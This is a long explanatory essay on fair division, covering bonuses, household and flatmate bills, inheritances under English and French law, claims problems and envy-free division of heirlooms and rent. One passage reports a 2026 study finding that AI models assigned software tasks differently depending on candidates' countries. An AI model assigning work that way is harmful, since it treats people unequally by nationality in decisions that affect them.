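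### Talent, illness and unequal assignments

Suppose Bruno is so gifted that he composes in 10 hours what would take most people 40. Paying him by the hour penalises him for his talent, while paying him by output rewards him for something he may have been born with. The accountability principle suggests counting his effort and ignoring his luck, but nobody can say how much of his speed comes from talent rather than years of practice.

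The best argument for paying by output is that the team would not have had the soundtrack without the composer's ability, wherever that ability came from. De Clippel and Rozen's spectators seemed to reason this way. They gave people's contributions about as much weight when the experimenters had assigned them at random as when people had earned them in a quiz. This is only weak evidence that the spectators didn't care about effort, because they did not know how hard the quiz was and may have attributed the quiz results to luck too.

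Illness seems easier, since *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness* (Konow, 1996) gives a physical handicap as an example of something that should not affect a person's share. Suppose Hana and Igor share a $7,000 bonus for a 12-week project, and Hana was ill for four of those weeks. Dividing by weeks worked gives Igor $4,200 and Hana $2,800. Ignoring the illness gives them $3,500 each. But if Igor worked evenings to cover for her and did the equivalent of four extra weeks, that effort was under his control, so it should count under the same principle. Crediting Igor with 16 weeks and Hana with 12 gives him $4,000 and her $3,000.

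Igor could still ask why the allowance for Hana's illness should come out of his bonus and not their employer's budget. This problem does not arise with student marks, because a teacher can make allowances for one student without lowering the others' marks. *AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution* (2025) proposes such an allowance, based on how long a student was absent relative to the length of the project.

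Contribution is also a doubtful basis when someone else decided who could contribute what. If a manager gives Nadia the biggest client and Omar the filing, Nadia will bring in more money however hard Omar works. Something similar happened in the research teams that Ross and colleagues studied. Only 8.63% of research staff appeared as an author or inventor, compared with 45.70% of faculty. Women were more likely to be research staff (47.81%, compared with 28.73% of men).

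AI models can create the same problem when they assign the work. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) found that candidates' countries affected which software tasks models gave them. Candidates from Nigeria, for example, were more likely to get programming tasks than highly collaborative ones. An assistant should therefore find out who chose the tasks before it recommends dividing a bonus by results. Omar has less reason to complain if he asked for the filing than if he wanted the client.

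## Shares by need or ability to pay, as in household costs

A split by contribution can leave someone with a bill they can't afford. People who object to this may have any of three ideas in mind, which are easy to confuse.

Giving by need means people get what they require, whatever they earn. If Ana has broken her ankle, she gets the only ground-floor bedroom in the holiday house, regardless of her $6,000 monthly income. Charging by income means people with more money pay more of a cost, even if nobody is in need. Equalising what people have left means setting the payments so that everyone has the same amount of money after paying.

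Here is the $1,200 house again, with Ben and Chloe still earning $3,000 each:

| Rule | Ana pays | Ben and Chloe each pay | Ana has left | Ben and Chloe each have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $400 | $400 | $5,600 | $2,600 |
| In proportion to income | $600 | $300 | $5,400 | $2,700 |
| In proportion to income above $2,500 | $933 | $133 | $5,067 | $2,867 |
| Equal amounts left | $2,400 | −$600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

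When the friends pay in proportion to income, each pays 10% of their income, so Ana still has twice as much left as Ben or Chloe. To equalise what they have left, she would have to pay for the whole house and also give Ben and Chloe $600 each. Few friends would suggest this, but couples who pool their money do something similar.

In the third row, everyone first keeps a floor of $2,500 for rent, food and so on, and they divide the bill in proportion to what remains, which is $3,500 for Ana and $500 for each of the others. The result depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of $2,000 Ana pays $800, and with a floor of $3,000 she pays the entire bill.

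The floor can also account for need. If Ben has two children and needs $3,000 a month to support them, he has nothing to spare. With his floor at $3,000 and the other two at $2,500, Ana pays $1,050, Chloe pays $150 and Ben pays nothing, although he and Chloe earn the same.

Governments use floors too. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, describe Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which pays 90% of care costs for families with incomes up to 83,280 Australian dollars. The rate falls by one percentage point for every 5,000 dollars above that. A family with an income of 183,280 dollars and care costs of 400 dollars a week would get 70%, or 280 dollars. The subsidy uses income as a guide to need, but income is only a rough guide because carers' fees also vary with things like location.

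### Need and taste

People divide the same things very differently depending on whether they think someone needs them or just likes them. In *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In one version, both want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each got 800 milligrams.

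Another version was about taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The numbers were the same as before, but only 28% of 122 respondents chose the same split. The most popular answer, chosen by 35%, was to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced the benefit that Smith got from the fruit:

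| Smith's benefit from either fruit, relative to Jones's from grapefruit | Chose equal benefits when the fruit met a need | Chose equal benefits when it was a matter of taste |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 82% | 28% |
| One fifth | 82% | 6% |
| One eleventh | 38% | Not reported |

So most respondents were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but not for being hard to please. Even for needs, their willingness had a limit. In the last row, equal benefits would leave Jones with only 2 grapefruit, which most people thought was too few. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, also found that people give more to the less efficient user when dividing by need, and more to the more efficient one when dividing by pleasure.

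Most respondents in the 1984 study were applicants to the Hebrew University, who answered the question at the end of their entrance exam by choosing from a short list. However, economists in Israel and the United States gave almost identical answers to the first question.

The distinction is harder to apply outside an experiment, because nobody labels the claims. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor who requires very expensive materials, which could be a need, a taste or something else. Heating is a more common example. Chloe may want the living room at 23 degrees because she has poor circulation, or because she likes wearing T-shirts in January. An assistant told only that "Chloe needs it warmer" can't tell which, and the reason could change what her flatmates consider fair.

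### Large needs and self-inflicted ones

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents had nothing to lose by being generous. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger, 2024) reports an experiment with real money, in which groups of three divided 24 points. Any two members who agreed on a split could set it for all three. Each person needed a certain number of points to reach a second stage, where they could earn more.

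When people could see one another's needs, groups met 83.4% of them, compared with 78.2% when needs were private. The difference came from people who needed more than 8 points, which was an equal share. Making needs visible raised the proportion of needs met by 20.9 percentage points for people who needed 9 points and by 34.4 percentage points for people who needed 12.

People with low needs tended to lose out when their group knew what they needed. Those groups often gave them exactly that amount, while groups that didn't know were more likely to split the points equally. Mendez and Kampik distinguish between giving people at least what they need and giving them exactly what they need, and here giving exactly that amount left some people with less money. Under Tesfatsion's surplus-egalitarian rule, they would also have received an equal share of whatever was left after everyone's needs were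 met.

People are less generous when they can blame someone for being in need. In *Need, Equity, and Accountability* (2020), Bauer, Meyer and colleagues asked 200 people in Germany to divide firewood between two neighbours who had each chopped half of it. One neighbour needed a warmer home because of a metabolic disease. Participants gave her 58% of the wood on average if she was born with the disease, and 53% if she got it by smoking heavily against her doctor's advice.

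Both figures are well below her share of the total need, which averaged 72% across the cases. When her share of the need rose from 60% to 86%, her share of the wood rose from 56% to 59% if she was blameless and fell from 54% to 52% if she had smoked. Another 203 people failed the comprehension checks, so the sample may be unusually attentive. But Bauer and colleagues' review of earlier studies also found that, with a few exceptions, people give less to those they hold responsible for their own need.

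The type of need also matters. *Winter is coming* (Bauer, Romann and colleagues, 2023) found that people consider some kinds of need more important than others. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the order as survival, decency, belonging and autonomy. A holiday with friends probably counts as belonging at best, so Ben's claim to help with the house is weaker than a claim to help with his groceries would be.

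### Couples with unequal pay

Suppose Ruth earns $5,000 a month, her partner Sam earns $2,500, and their household bills come to $3,000. If they pay half each, Ruth has $3,500 left and Sam has $1,000. If they pay in proportion to income, she pays $2,000 and he pays $1,000, which leaves them with $3,000 and $1,500. If they pool their pay and share what remains after the bills, they have $2,250 each.

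In YouGov's *What is the fairest way for couples to split household bills*, 48% of Britons said couples should split bills according to income, and 37% said 50-50. Couples in which both partners work held almost the same views, but 46% of them split bills 50-50 and 38% by income. Where one partner earned notably more, 49% split bills by income and a third split them 50-50.

Married couples are less likely to pool all their money than they used to be. Jason (2026), in *For Married Couples*, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 40% hold all their bank accounts jointly, down from 53% in 1996. Bankrate's *Most Couples Keep At Least Some Of Their Money Separate* (2026) reports that 38% of American couples who are married or live together combine their finances completely, 36% have a mixture of joint and separate accounts, and 26% keep everything separate (51% among 18- to 29-year-olds).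 A joint account doesn't guarantee equal spending, though, and partners with separate accounts may still pay each other's bills.

The best argument for pooling is that a couple's pay often depends on decisions they made together. If Sam works part-time to look after their children, Ruth can work late because he is at home. If she earns twice as much as he does, splitting bills by income would still leave her with twice as much spending money.

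The main argument against pooling is that people want some money they don't have to account for. Lancaster University's *Gender revolutions in who holds the purse strings* describes a study of 11,730 heterosexual couples in the UK, in which women who earned as much as their partners increasingly managed their money separately. The study links this to a sense of autonomy from having their own earnings. Pooling also removes any personal reward for earning more. In a US survey experiment reported in *Inequality and the Household Economy*, respondents thought the higher earner should keep more money for personal use. Splitting bills by income allows this, which may be why it appeals as a compromise.

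People's incomes probably affect their views too. According to Actuarial Post's *Couples prioritize Netflix and Gym over Life Insurance*, 27% of lower earners would prefer to split bills by income, compared with 18% of higher earners. If only one partner is talking to an assistant, it may help the assistant to know whether that partner is the higher or lower earner.

### Flatmates with unequal pay

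In *Need-based Justice beyond Close Social Ties*, Kittel, Schwaninger and Szendrö (2022) observe that people usually think close relationships are crucial to sharing by need. Flatmates, who are usually less close than couples, do mostly split their bills equally. In a survey for the lender Moneyboat, summarised in IFA Magazine's *New study has revealed the UK’s attitudes*, 68% of people living with friends or housemates split bills equally and 14% split them by income. Among all respondents, 52% thought an equal split was fair even if someone earned more.

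Pooling money is rarely sensible for flatmates. MoneyHelper's *How to split rent and bills fairly* advises most of them against opening a joint account, because it links their credit histories and lets any holder withdraw money.

Splitting bills equally doesn't prevent arguments about pay. In SpareRoom's *Different salaries, same flatshare*, 43% of UK flatmates said differences in pay had caused problems at home. Heating and energy use was the most common cause of tension (77%), ahead of contributions to bills (52%) and rent (39%). One reason may be that a flatmate with plenty of money can turn up the heating without worrying about the bill, while the others have to pay part of it.

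Income can also be a poor measure of what someone can afford. *'She requested 85p on Splitwise'* (Smith, 2026) describes two housemates who received an electricity bill £1,500 higher than they expected. One got £750 from his father and wanted to pay without thinking about it. The other, Patrick, couldn't afford to, and spent three months disputing the bill, which turned out to be based on a wrong meter reading. A split by income would not have counted the father's money. Income also leaves out savings, debts and dependants.

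### Checking what people need

Need is harder to verify than headcount or hours. Kittel and colleagues' 2024 paper points out that people may exaggerate their needs to get more, or be too ashamed to mention them. Sharing by need can therefore give larger shares to people who are more willing to complain.

This is a good reason to be cautious about large claims from strangers, but it is less of a problem among friends, who often know roughly how the others live. Ignoring need can also cause mistakes. If Ben really has nothing to spare, charging him $400 is a larger error than excusing him from $100 he could have paid.

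Asking for proof would reduce the errors but intrude on people's privacy. In a laboratory experiment with low-income couples in Kenya, *Show You the Money* found that 36% of wives and 26% of husbands gave up money to keep their earnings hidden from their spouse. Another 20% of wives and 31% of husbands paid to reveal theirs, so not everyone wants secrecy.

An assistant could collect each person's income in private and announce only what each person owes, but this may not keep the incomes secret. If Ben earns $3,000 and pays $300, he knows the rate is 10%. When he hears that Ana is paying $600, he can work out that she earns $6,000. The friends would reveal less by agreeing on rough weights, such as 2 to 1 to 1, without explaining where they came from.

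### A tax among friends

Ana might accept a government taxing her more than Ben but object to Ben charging her more than himself. She stays only two nights, so paying $600 means paying $300 a night, while Ben and Chloe pay $75 a night. In *How should couples split household costs when one earns twice as much*, the anonymous Mumsnet forum poster ourSusie (2026) complains that paying by percentage "fostered a power play".

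Charging by income also affects what people choose. Each extra dollar spent on the house costs Ben 33 cents under an equal split, 25 cents if they pay by income, and 11 cents with the $2,500 floor. The smaller his share, the more reason he has to vote for the house with a hot tub, much as diners order more when others share the bill.

A defender of income-based shares can reply that $400 is 13% of Ben's monthly income but only 7% of Ana's. If Ana was the one who wanted an expensive house, it seems odd to describe her larger payment as a subsidy to Ben.

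If the friends talk before they book, they can avoid much of this dispute. Suppose Ben and Chloe would be happy with a $600 house, and Ana wants one for $1,200. They could split the first $600 equally and let Ana pay the rest, so that she pays $800 and the others pay $200 each. Nobody has to reveal an income, and Ben can't choose extras that Ana would have to pay for. They have to be honest about which house they would have chosen, though, and this won't help if even the cheaper one is too expensive for Ben.

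### When someone can't afford to join in

An equal split can also exclude people. In the SpareRoom survey, 29% said they had missed a chance to rent with a friend because of the difference in their salaries.

An equal split may also leave the others worse off. Suppose Ben can spare at most $250 for the holiday. If everyone has to pay $400, he stays at home, and Ana and Chloe pay $600 each for the same house. If they let him come for $250, they pay $475 each, so they save $125 each and have his company. But this gives Chloe a reason to say that $250 is her limit as well, which would increase Ana's bill to $700.

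Sometimes the whole group goes without something because one member has little money to spare. A writer on SpareRoom's blog had £300 a month left after rent and vetoed a cleaner that the other flatmates wanted. The others could have paid for the cleaner themselves, if they didn't mind the writer benefiting without paying.

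## Prior claims, as in inheritances

Headcount, contribution and need are ways to divide money that nobody has a right to yet. Often somebody has a prior claim to some of the money. If Ben and Chloe promised to repay Ana's deposit on the holiday house, they owe her that money however they split the rest of the bill.

Suppose Walter, a widower with three adult children, Grace, Hugo and Iris, dies in England and leaves £300,000. Grace gave up her job for four years to look after him, and she asks an assistant how the family should divide the money fairly. A split by contribution might give her more than half. But if Walter left no will, each child already has a right to £100,000, and Grace has no claim to any of Hugo's share, even though he rarely visited.

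### Writing a will, filling its gaps and departing from it

If Walter is still writing his will, he can choose the basis of division, within the limits his country sets. He can reward Grace's care, help whichever child earns least, or treat all three alike.

Once he has died, his heirs have much less to decide. He may have written only that the children should share his belongings equally, so they have to work out who gets the piano. They could do this by asking what each object is worth to each of them. But heirs can't fill every gap in a will as they like. The solicitor Sharon Crosby explains in *The Gazette*, the UK's official public record, that if a will fails to cover some of the money, for instance because a person it names has died, that part passes under the intestacy rules, which are the rules for people who die without a valid will.

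Heirs may also want to depart from the will or the intestacy rules. The UK government's *Change a will after a death* says they can do this within two years of the death if everyone who would be worse off agrees. A letter can be enough to make the change. But Crosby warns that nobody can change the share of a child under 18, or of an adult who lacks mental capacity, without a court order.

Grace and Hugo can't outvote Iris. If Hugo thinks Grace deserves more and Iris disagrees, he can give Grace £20,000 of his own share. Grace then ends up with £120,000, Hugo with £80,000 and Iris with £100,000.

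### Two legal systems

French law reserves part of every estate for the children. According to *What are the rules for inheriting?*, on the French government's information site Service Public, the reserved part is half of the estate for one child, two-thirds for two, and three-quarters for three or more. If Walter had lived in France and left €300,000, each child would have a right to €75,000, and he could leave the remaining €75,000 to anyone, so he could leave Grace at most €150,000.

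In England and Wales he could leave her everything. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* describes people's freedom to decide who inherits as the "cornerstone" of succession law there. Hugo and Iris could still go to court under the *Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975*, but a child can ask only for what is reasonable for their maintenance. The court must consider everyone's needs and resources, Walter's obligations to them, the size of the estate, any disability and anything else that seems relevant.

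The Act treats carers differently depending on how they were related to the person who died. When a husband, wife or live-in partner applies, the court must consider what they contributed by caring for the family. The Act does not list this factor for children. If Walter had left everything to Hugo, Grace could raise her years of care only as another relevant matter. But the court would also have to consider her needs and earning capacity, which four years out of work may well have affected. She might therefore do better by showing that she is short of money than by asking to be rewarded for her care. Even then, *You're acting like a child…* (Kilcoyne, 2025) notes that lawyers used to think such claims were far more difficult for adult children than for minors.

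*La « question » de la réserve héréditaire* (Fulchiron, 2023) describes the fierce French debate over reserved shares, in which opponents appeal to individual freedom and supporters to solidarity between generations. The best argument for freedom is that Walter knows more about his children than any legislator does. But he may be frail and dependent on one of them. The Law Commission thinks it is too difficult to challenge a will made under somebody's influence, because the pressure often comes from someone close, in private. It recommends letting courts infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. If Grace asks an assistant to draft a will in which Walter leaves her everything, she may be passing on his wishes or replacing them with her own, and her message could look the same either way.

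Both countries' rules can produce results that a family doesn't expect. In England and Wales, if Walter had remarried and died without a will, his wife would get his belongings, the first £322,000 and half of the rest. His children would get nothing from an estate of £300,000. Stepchildren and unmarried partners inherit nothing under these rules, however long they lived with him. Which?'s *Intestacy rules* reports that the government is consulting on giving unmarried partners a right to inherit, so an assistant that relies on what it learned in training could soon be wrong.

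### When claims exceed the estate

Prior claims can also conflict with one another. Suppose Walter's will leaves £100,000 to Iris, £200,000 to Hugo and £300,000 to Grace, but after a bad investment there is only £200,000 left. Economists call this a claims problem. Here are four ways to solve it, in thousands of pounds:

| Rule | Iris (claims 100) | Hugo (claims 200) | Grace (claims 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
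| In proportion to claims | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmudic rule | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Under the proportional rule, every claimant receives 33 pence per pound claimed, so nobody can gain by splitting a large claim into several small ones.

Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody can get more than they claimed. This protects people with small claims. Iris gets two-thirds of what Walter left her, and Grace gets less than a quarter. But if Grace could divide her claim among three people with claims of £100,000 each, the five claimants would each get £40,000, and her side would get £120,000.

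The equal losses rule protects people with large claims. The estate is £400,000 short, which is about £133,300 per person. Iris can't lose more than the £100,000 she claims, so she gets nothing and the other two lose £150,000 each.

The last row comes from the Talmud, which discusses a man who dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300 zuz (a silver coin). If his estate is worth 100, they get 33.3 each. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division looks equal, the last looks proportional, and the middle one looks like neither. In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that a single rule produces all three.

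They started from another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes that half of the garment belongs to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. The two claimants split that half equally, so the first gets three-quarters of the garment and the second gets one-quarter.

Aumann and Maschler's rule divides an estate so that every pair of claimants shares their combined amount in this way. Iris and Hugo get 125 between them. Iris claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to Hugo, who concedes nothing because he claims more than 125. They split the remaining 100 equally, which gives Iris 50 and Hugo 75. Hugo and Grace get 150 between them and both claim at least that much, so they get 75 each. No other division of the 200 does this for every pair. Under this rule, nobody gets more than half of their claim while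 somebody else gets less than half of theirs.

Iris does best under equal awards, Hugo under the Talmudic rule and Grace under equal losses. Splitting in proportion to claims gives none of them their best or worst result, and it is the rule the law normally uses today. An assistant should therefore check whether the law already settles the matter before it offers a choice of rules. The choice is more open when, say, someone owes money to three friends and can't repay them all.

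### How parents divide their estates

Most parents with wills treat their children equally, but many don't. In *Unequal bequests*, Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso (2023) studied Americans over 50 who had a will and more than one child. The proportion planning to treat their children unequally rose from about 27% in 1995 to more than 36% in 2014. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Parents Increasingly Divide Bequests Unequally* (2015), showed a much steeper rise, from 16% in 1995 to 35% in 2010.

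Much of the inequality involves stepchildren and estranged children. Among parents with both stepchildren and children of their own, 62% planned an unequal division, compared with about a quarter of those with only their own children. So did 53% of parents who had gone a year without contact with at least one of their children. The difference for stepchildren shrank, and often disappeared, if they had lived with the step-parent long enough. When someone asks for an equal split "between the children", an assistant may need to ask which children they mean.

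Care and need can also affect how parents divide an estate. Francesconi and colleagues cite a study in which mothers were more likely to plan unequal shares if they were in poor health or their children's incomes differed widely. In another American study, children whose parents expected care from them were only 3 percentage points more likely than their siblings to be in the will, but 15 points more likely to be on a life insurance policy. Parents may reward care in ways the will doesn't show.

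Of the parents in the American survey who died, 38% had no will. About three-quarters of black and Hispanic parents lacked one, compared with about a third of white non-Hispanic parents. Under American intestacy laws, the dead person's biological and adopted children share equally whatever the surviving spouse doesn't get, regardless of who visited. Some parents may leave no will because they are happy with this, but others may not know the rules, so it would be a mistake to assume that a parent who died without a will deliberately chose an equal split.

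*Bequest Division* (Lekfuangfu, Olivera and Van Kerm, 2025) used reports from the families of 4,218 people in Europe who had left something to two or more children. Unequal division ranged from about 5% of cases in Sweden to 25% in Poland. These figures include people without wills, so they aren't directly comparable with the American ones. Parents were more likely to divide their estates unequally if some children had been in closer contact with them, or if the children's incomes differed. Some families said the unequal shares made up for earlier gifts. If Walter had given Iris £50,000 towards a flat, for example, he might leave her less in order to treat the three children equally over his lifetime.

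The reports did not record which child got more, so Lekfuangfu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 2,035 people in Belgium, France and Germany how an elderly father should divide his money between two children. When one child had done more to care for him, participants gave that child about 12 percentage points more than the other, or roughly 56% to 44%. A poorer child got about 5 points more than a richer sibling, and a harder-working child got about 2 points more than a lazier one.

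When the siblings were a brother and a sister, a daughter who did more of the caring got slightly more (1.7 points) than a son who did the same.

### Whether inherited money counts as earned

Inherited money also affects other divisions. Suppose Noor and Leo buy a flat together, and Noor puts in £60,000 that her grandmother left her. If they divide ownership by contribution, Leo might say that Noor got this money by luck and that it shouldn't count in full. Noor might reply that her grandmother worked for it and wanted her to have it.

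Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, explain why this is hard for people who believe in rewarding effort. It seems fair to let the grandmother pass on what she earned, but Noor did no more to earn it than Leo did. Freyer and Guenther asked 543 Americans to act as impartial spectators and redistribute $10 between two other people. On average, spectators removed about 80% of the inequality when a random draw had set the original shares, about 5% when the two people had worked for their shares, and about 8% when each person had instead benefited from a friend's work. Spectators therefore treated a friend's effort almost like the person's own.

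Lu (2024), in *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, found less tolerance for help from parents. In this experiment, university students and their parents completed tasks. Spectators then considered pairs of students in which one had 6 points and the other had none, and decided whether to redistribute them. There were 2,824 spectators in the US and 2,713 in China. On average, they left the richer student with the following shares, where 50% would mean complete equality:

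| Source of the richer student's points | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance | 84% | 81% |
| Own luck | 75% | 76% |
| Parent's performance | 71% | 77% |
| Parent's luck | 67% | 75% |

In the same terms as the other experiment, Americans removed 32% of the gap when students had earned the points themselves and 58% when a parent had earned them. The Chinese figures were 38% and 46%. The results were similar when parents had no choice about giving the points away, so spectators seem to have objected mainly to only some parents having anything to give.

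The designs may explain some of the disagreement. Freyer and Guenther say that theirs is not tailored to inheritances, since the workers could not decide who got their earnings and the sums were tiny. Lu's experiment used real parents, who kept most of what they earned, which is closer to how rich families pass on money. But it also involved small sums, and nobody had died. An assistant therefore has little basis for telling Noor and Leo whether most people would count her £60,000 in full. Neither experiment helps much with Grace, Hugo and Iris, who all had the same father.

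### The sibling who gave up work

Suppose Grace earned £30,000 a year before she stopped work, so she lost £120,000 in pay over the four years. She lived in Walter's house and saved £30,000 in rent. Hiring a carer would have cost Walter £60,000. Here are some ways to divide the £300,000:

| Rule | Grace | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Grace gets 12 percentage points more than each sibling | £124,000 | £88,000 | £88,000 |
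| Cost of a carer to Grace, then an equal split | £140,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Lost pay minus saved rent to Grace, then an equal split | £160,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| All lost pay to Grace, then an equal split | £180,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |

The second row uses the gap from Lekfuangfu and colleagues' experiment, which is a weak basis for it because their participants considered only two children and the caring child had not given up a job.

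Grace has a good argument for the third row. If Walter had hired a carer, he would have left £240,000, and each child would have inherited £80,000. Paying Grace £60,000 first still leaves Hugo and Iris with £80,000 each. Iris could reply that Walter had four years to write a will or pay Grace a wage, and did neither. He may have thought free lodging was enough, or he may never have got round to it.

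If Walter is still alive, he can settle this himself. Under English law he could choose any row, although his other children might have a claim for maintenance. Under French law, with the same sum in euros, the last two rows would give Grace more than the €150,000 limit. He could also agree in writing to pay her for her work. That would make her a creditor, and an estate normally pays its debts before the heirs get anything.

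If Walter died without a will, only the first row shows what each child has a right to, and the other rows are proposals that Hugo and Iris can refuse. An assistant can tell Grace this and still help her explain to Hugo and Iris why £140,000 seems reasonable. It should also ask whether Walter promised her anything, since English courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone gave up a lot because they relied on it. If Iris had died before Walter and left a ten-year-old son, the boy would inherit her share, and the family could not reduce it without going to court.

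Grace also has a deadline for claiming maintenance, which is six months from the date when somebody gets legal authority to deal with the estate. If she spends a year trying to persuade her siblings, she will probably need the court's permission to claim.

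## Shares by each person's own valuation, as in belongings and chores

Grace, Hugo and Iris can divide Walter's £300,000 exactly, but he also left a piano, a car, a painting and a watch. The piano might sell for £500. Grace learned to play on it and would never part with it for that, while Hugo has nowhere to put it. If they sell everything and share the money, they lose most of what they care about. Flatmates have a similar problem if they divide rooms by floor area and chores by hours, without considering who wants the balcony and who hates ironing. But because people want different things, everyone can end up with more than an equal share of what they want.

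Suppose Iris lives abroad and wants none of the belongings. Grace and Hugo each spread 100 points over the four items:

| | Piano | Car | Painting | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Hugo | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If Grace takes the piano and the car, she gets 75 points by her own valuation. Hugo gets the painting and the watch, which are worth 60 to him.

### Three tests of a division

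A fair share is a bundle worth at least 1/n of the whole to its owner, where n is the number of parties. For Grace and Hugo, that means at least 50 points each. A division is equitable if all parties value their own bundles equally, and envy-free if no party would rather have another's bundle. Grace and Hugo's division is envy-free and gives both a fair share, but it isn't equitable, because one values their own bundle at 75 points and the other at 60.

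The tests of fair share and envy-freeness always agree when there are two people, since anyone who has at least half can't think the other person has more. They can disagree when there are three. If Iris joined and got 35 points' worth, she would have a fair share but might still value Grace's bundle at 50. An equitable division can also be bad. If Grace and Hugo each got things worth 40 points to them, they would be equally satisfied, but both would rather swap.

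Equitability requires comparing one person's points with another's. This is awkward because everyone has 100 points to spend, however much they care, so 60 points may mean less to Hugo than to Grace. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) explains that economists developed tests such as envy-freeness to avoid these comparisons. To apply that test, Grace only has to decide whether she would prefer Hugo's pile to her own.

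Economists also ask whether a division is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

### When nobody can cut the items up

Sometimes no division of whole items passes these tests. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) examined 391 real disputes from the website Spliddit. About half of those between two people had an efficient division that gave both a fair share without splitting any item. For the rest, people can share an item, make up the difference with money, or accept a weaker test.

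One weaker test, envy-freeness up to one item, allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. Suppose Grace gets the car and the painting, which she values at 45 points together, and Hugo gets the piano and the watch, which she values at 55 together. She envies him, but she wouldn't if he didn't have the watch.

Another is the maximin share, the most that a person could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into n piles and then getting the worst pile. The most even piles Grace can make are worth 45 and 55 to her, so her maximin share is 45. Hugo can make two piles worth 50 each to him, so his is 50.

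Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, note that if a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, a division that is envy-free up to one item always exists and a computer can find it quickly. A division giving everyone their maximin share, they add, may not exist. Both tests can be very weak. If Walter had left only a house, giving it to Hugo and nothing to Grace would pass both. Grace would have nothing to envy once the house was removed from Hugo's share, and if she had split the estate into two piles herself, one would have been empty. The tests are reasonable for a roomful of small things, but passing them does little to justify an unequal division of one large thing.

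### Divide and choose, and adjusted winner

In divide and choose, one person makes two piles and the other picks one, and neither has to reveal any points. If Grace divides, she might put the piano with the watch and the car with the painting, the most even split she can make. Hugo values both piles at 50. If he takes the car and the painting, he has 50 and she has 55, and neither envies the other. But they would both gain by swapping the watch for the car, which would give her 75 and him 60.

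A divider who knows the other person's tastes can exploit them. Grace could put the piano with the car from the start, expecting Hugo to prefer the other pile. If she is wrong and he takes the piano and the car, she is left with 25.

Brams and Taylor's adjusted winner procedure asks for more information and usually makes better use of it. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, describe how it works for two people:

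1. Both people tell a mediator how many points they give each item.
2. Each item goes to the person who gave it more points. Grace gets the piano and the car (75), and Hugo gets the painting and the watch (60).
3. The person who is ahead hands over items, or parts of them, until both have the same number of points. They start with the item where the ratio between the two valuations is smallest.

The ratio of Grace's points to Hugo's is 30 to 20 for the car and 45 to 20 for the piano, so she starts by sharing the car. If she gives him 30% of it, she loses 9 points and he gains 6, which leaves them with 66 each. In practice, she might keep the car and pay him 30% of its price.

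If both people are honest, the result is envy-free, equitable and Pareto optimal, and they never have to split more than one item. But suppose Grace finds out Hugo's points and reports 35 for the piano, 25 for the car, and 20 each for the painting and the watch. She still wins the piano and the car. Both siblings now have 60 reported points, so she hands over nothing and keeps items she really values at 75. In general, a person gains by moving their reports towards the other's, as long as they don't move so far that they lose the items they want.

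Aziz and colleagues point out that an honest person still gets at least half by their own valuation, whatever the other person reports. Hugo has lost 6 points, but his remaining 60 still give him his fair share. If both people try to exploit the procedure, they may misjudge each other. Hosseini and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants' strategic behaviour destroyed the fairness a procedure would otherwise have guaranteed.

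### Rooms and rent

Rent is easier to divide than heirlooms, because flatmates can adjust how much each person pays to make up for differences between the rooms. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) explains that an envy-free solution always exists if each person's satisfaction is the value they place on their room minus their rent.

Suppose Priya and Tom rent a two-bedroom flat for $1,800, and each divides the rent between the rooms, as Spliddit's users did. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes this as, in effect, proposing a set of prices.

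| | Large room | Small room |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | $1,100 | $700 |
| Tom | $1,000 | $800 |

The first step is to assign the rooms to maximize the total value. Priya gets the large room and Tom the small one, for a total of $1,900. The second step is to set the rents. Any rent for Priya from $1,000 to $1,100 is envy-free. Below that range, Tom would rather have her room, and above it, she would rather have his.

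That leaves $100 to argue over, and with other numbers it could be much more. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, by Gal, Mash and colleagues, describes a real case in which one envy-free solution left three tenants with benefits (the value of each tenant's room minus its rent) of $21, $186 and $825. Another envy-free solution gave all three $344. In April 2015 Spliddit switched to choosing the envy-free rents that make the smallest benefit as large as possible. For Priya and Tom, those rents are $1,050 and $750, so each pays $50 less than they think their room is worth.

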